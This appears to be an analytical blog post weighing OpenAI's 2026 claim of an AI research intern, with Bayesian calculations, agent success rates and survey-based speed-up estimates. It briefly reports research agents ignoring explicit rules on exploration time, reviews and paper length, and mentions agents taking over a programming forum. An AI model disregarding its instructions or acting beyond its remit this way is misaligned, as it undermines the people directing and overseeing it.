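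Greenblatt's formula gives the staff speed-up needed for a given speed-up in progress. With his preferred labour exponent of 0.55, a progress speed-up of 1.25 requires a staff speed-up of about 1.8, and a progress speed-up of 2 requires about 5.3. The support channel and the experiment counts could easily fit a staff speed-up of 1.8, but a claim of 5.3 would need much more evidence.

The post contains one clue about the next step, from staff to progress. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible cyber abilities. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%.

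Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concludes that restrictions on one model may just move computing power to other research. The speed of the move suggests that teams had more experiments waiting than their chips could run. Where chips are the main limit, making staff faster speeds up progress less.

### Motive, record and outside checks

OpenAI had set the deadline itself and had the usual reasons to look successful. Spider's Web also asks whether the announcement was a smokescreen, since it came days after news that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming forum. The deadline counts against this, because Altman had named September 2026 eleven months earlier and OpenAI would have had to report on the goal around then anyway. OpenAI could still have presented its progress more favourably because of the forum news.

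OpenAI named the goal in advance, which counts in its favour because it couldn't choose the milestone afterwards to match what its agents were good at. But this only helps if a failure would have been visible. OpenAI set no pass mark, so a somewhat weaker system could probably have met the definition too.

No outsider appears to have confirmed OpenAI's declaration. In the closest test, by Kirgis and colleagues, agents attempted the same questions as two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the attempts. The rejections don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because the questions were open-ended and OpenAI claims only well-defined tasks.

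AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. This bears on the phrase "under human direction", since an intern working under direction has to follow instructions. However, the agents in the main test ran on an Anthropic model, and OpenAI's staff may catch such lapses early.

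Some well-informed readers learned little from the post. A new OpenAI employee, who describes himself as cautious about acceleration, shared it on LessWrong and welcomed the transparency. One reader was glad to have some of the information but doubted it had much of an audience, because people who could follow the details would mostly find them unsurprising.

### An illustrative update

The calculation below turns these judgments into numbers. It estimates OpenAI's progress speed-up in early September 2026, using three ranges: below 1.25, from 1.25 to 2, and above 2. Every input is a guess, chosen to show how the calculation works.

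The starting probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15% are meant to reflect what a careful reader might have believed before the announcement. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, a range that includes the first boundary.

The reader then estimates how likely OpenAI would have been to declare the goal met in each case. If AI had barely sped up progress, OpenAI might still have declared it met half the time, because it wrote the definition. The reader guesses 0.8 for the middle range and 0.9 for the top one, since even a company with very good agents might have waited or set itself a stricter test.

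Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.20, 0.36 and 0.135, which add up to 0.695. Dividing each by that total gives 29%, 52% and 19%.

The same steps apply to the report that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed an intervention. The likelihoods are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The last is lowest because a company whose progress had more than doubled would probably have agents that need less help.

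| | Below 1.25 | 1.25 to 2 | Above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Likelihood of the declaration | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| After the declaration | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Likelihood of the intervention figure | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After both | 35% | 54% | 10% |

The two statements partly offset each other, so the reader is a little more confident in the middle range and a little less confident in a doubling than before OpenAI published them.

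Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so halving all three likelihoods of the declaration would not change the result. The next table shows the result after both statements when one set of inputs is changed at a time.

| Change | Below 1.25 | 1.25 to 2 | Above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 54% | 10% |
| Start at 60%, 33% and 7% | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Start at 20%, 50% and 30% | 18% | 61% | 21% |
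| Declaration: 0.8 instead of 0.5 below 1.25 | 47% | 45% | 8% |
| Declaration: 0.2 instead of 0.5 below 1.25 | 18% | 69% | 13% |
| Interventions: 0.5 instead of 0.3 above 2 | 33% | 51% | 16% |
| Interventions: 0.1 instead of 0.3 above 2 | 38% | 58% | 4% |

A sceptic and an enthusiast who agree on every likelihood still disagree strongly after reading the post, because its evidence is too weak to outweigh their different starting probabilities.

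The other important input is how likely OpenAI was to declare success without much of a speed-up. If that likelihood were 0.2, the probability of the lowest range would fall from 40% to 18%. A value of 0.2 would be reasonable if OpenAI had published an exact test in October 2025 and let outsiders mark it. If the likelihood were 0.8, the declaration would be almost no evidence of a larger speed-up.

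The 0.3 for interventions now looks too low. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled while people mostly used AI as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions. A company can therefore nearly double its progress even when its staff keep intervening. A reader who raises the 0.3 to 0.5 gets a 16% probability of a speed-up above 2, close to their starting estimate.

METR's report could also change the starting point. It estimates Anthropic's overall acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and attributes most of it to AI. Someone who thinks OpenAI is in a similar position might start from the row with 20%, 50% and 30%. But that uses November's evidence about Anthropic to judge OpenAI's position in September, so the report should shift the starting point only partway.

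### Why the other figures don't get their own turn

Repeating the calculation for the agent-workdays, the spending and the number of researchers who run several agents at once would overstate the evidence, because OpenAI could then raise the probability of a doubling just by publishing more charts. If each figure had the same likelihoods as the declaration (0.5, 0.8 and 0.9), multiplying all four together would leave 8% for a speed-up below 1.25, 60% for the middle range and 32% for a speed-up above 2. With ten such figures, the top range would reach 52% and the lowest would fall below 1%.

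Running time, spending and the number of simultaneous agents all measure how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, so the figures aren't independent. If the researchers use agents heavily, all three will almost certainly be high whether or not progress has sped up.

In the extreme case, suppose that OpenAI publishes all four statements if heavy use occurs and none of them otherwise. Heavy use has a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9 in the three ranges, so the probability of seeing all four statements is the same as the probability of seeing one. The first statement changes the reader's probabilities for the ranges to 29%, 52% and 19%, and the other three statements leave them unchanged.

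Real figures are somewhere between these extremes. For instance, the support channel adds some evidence beyond the spending, because staff could spend a lot on agents that don't solve their problems. A reader should judge each new figure by how likely it would be in each range, given everything they already know. The same applies to the 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 for interventions, which are likelihoods given that the company has just declared its goal met.

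OpenAI also decided which charts to publish. If it left out disappointing ones, the published charts would all be biased in the same direction. Errors in its records of agent use would affect several charts at once.

Repeating a figure adds even less evidence. Three days after the post, The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* repeated the 3.1 figure from an OpenAI update about its products and users. A reader who saw it in four places had still seen only one measurement. The same update contained a new claim, that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of running OpenAI's models for customers by 20%. This claim comes from different records and measures a result rather than activity, so it deserves some separate weight, though "helped" leaves unclear how much the model contributed.

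### What OpenAI published in November

OpenAI released a second report on November 18, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). It fills some of the gaps in the first by estimating how often agents succeed on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

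Agents were improving quickly, but in October they still failed to finish most day-long tasks alone. If a task of a few days consisted of three such tasks in a row, each with a 35% chance of success, an agent would complete all three without help about 4% of the time. A person who corrected the agent after each stage could raise that rate a lot. So the intern exists by the September definition, but it needs substantial human direction.

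The success rate also varies widely with the type of work:

| Task | Agents succeed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and for environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

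OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate, and the table shows how large that part could be. Suppose agents did only the last kind of work in March and succeeded 25% of the time. If 39% of their tasks had shifted to monitoring by October, the overall success rate would be 46% with no improvement in the models. This is an extreme case, but OpenAI said in September that monitoring and technical help, the two categories with the highest success rates in the table, were among those that had grown notably.

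The median researcher's AI use kept growing, from $1,500 worth a day in September to $2,400 in October. Infobae gives the running time as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, whereas September's figure of 3.1 was per human workday. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per workday. Running time would then have grown 2.6-fold since August, not the 1.8-fold you get by comparing the two figures directly.

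The most useful new evidence is a survey of 101 research staff. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, the agents make each person 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as productive. The second answer can be used to estimate the labour exponent, which measures how much labour matters compared with chips. In the model where research depends on labour and computing power, this productivity gain offsets a 30% loss of chips if the exponent is about 0.41. Research would then be 1.67^0.41 = 1.23 times as fast. If research accounts for two-thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, the progress speed-up is about 1.16. With his labour exponent of 0.55, the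 progress speed-up is about 1.22.

This points to a speed-up just below 1.25, lower than the illustrative update suggests, but it is still calculated from hypothetical answers. Staff may have imagined losing only the newest agents and keeping older ones, which would make the full effect of AI larger than 1.67. Losing colleagues is also disruptive in ways this calculation leaves out. On the other hand, people tend to overrate tools they use all day.

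The source of the ideas has also begun to change. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

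TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. It also describes trying out experimental tools in one day instead of several.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. In the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that Astra is the first model it has deployed externally to reach the "High" capability threshold for AI self-improvement. Unlike the intern declaration, this finding brings extra safeguards and scrutiny, so OpenAI had less reason to report it if it was false.

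In the 2025 version of its safety policy, OpenAI defined High as help equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. In an internal poll that seems to follow that wording, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to such an engineer plus a 2024 model. If an extra engineer for each researcher doubles the available labour, progress is about 1.3 times as fast with Greenblatt's exponent, and only about 1.15 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3. A model can therefore reach High well before it doubles the pace of progress.

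OpenAI also reported that its models' scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 1.17 times Epoch AI's, but the two indexes use different tests, and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version. Neither rate shows how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

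Anthropic's scores have accelerated far more than OpenAI's, which could mean that AI is helping Anthropic's research more. thezvi raises the possibility that part of the acceleration comes from catching up, since Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's index and now matches it.
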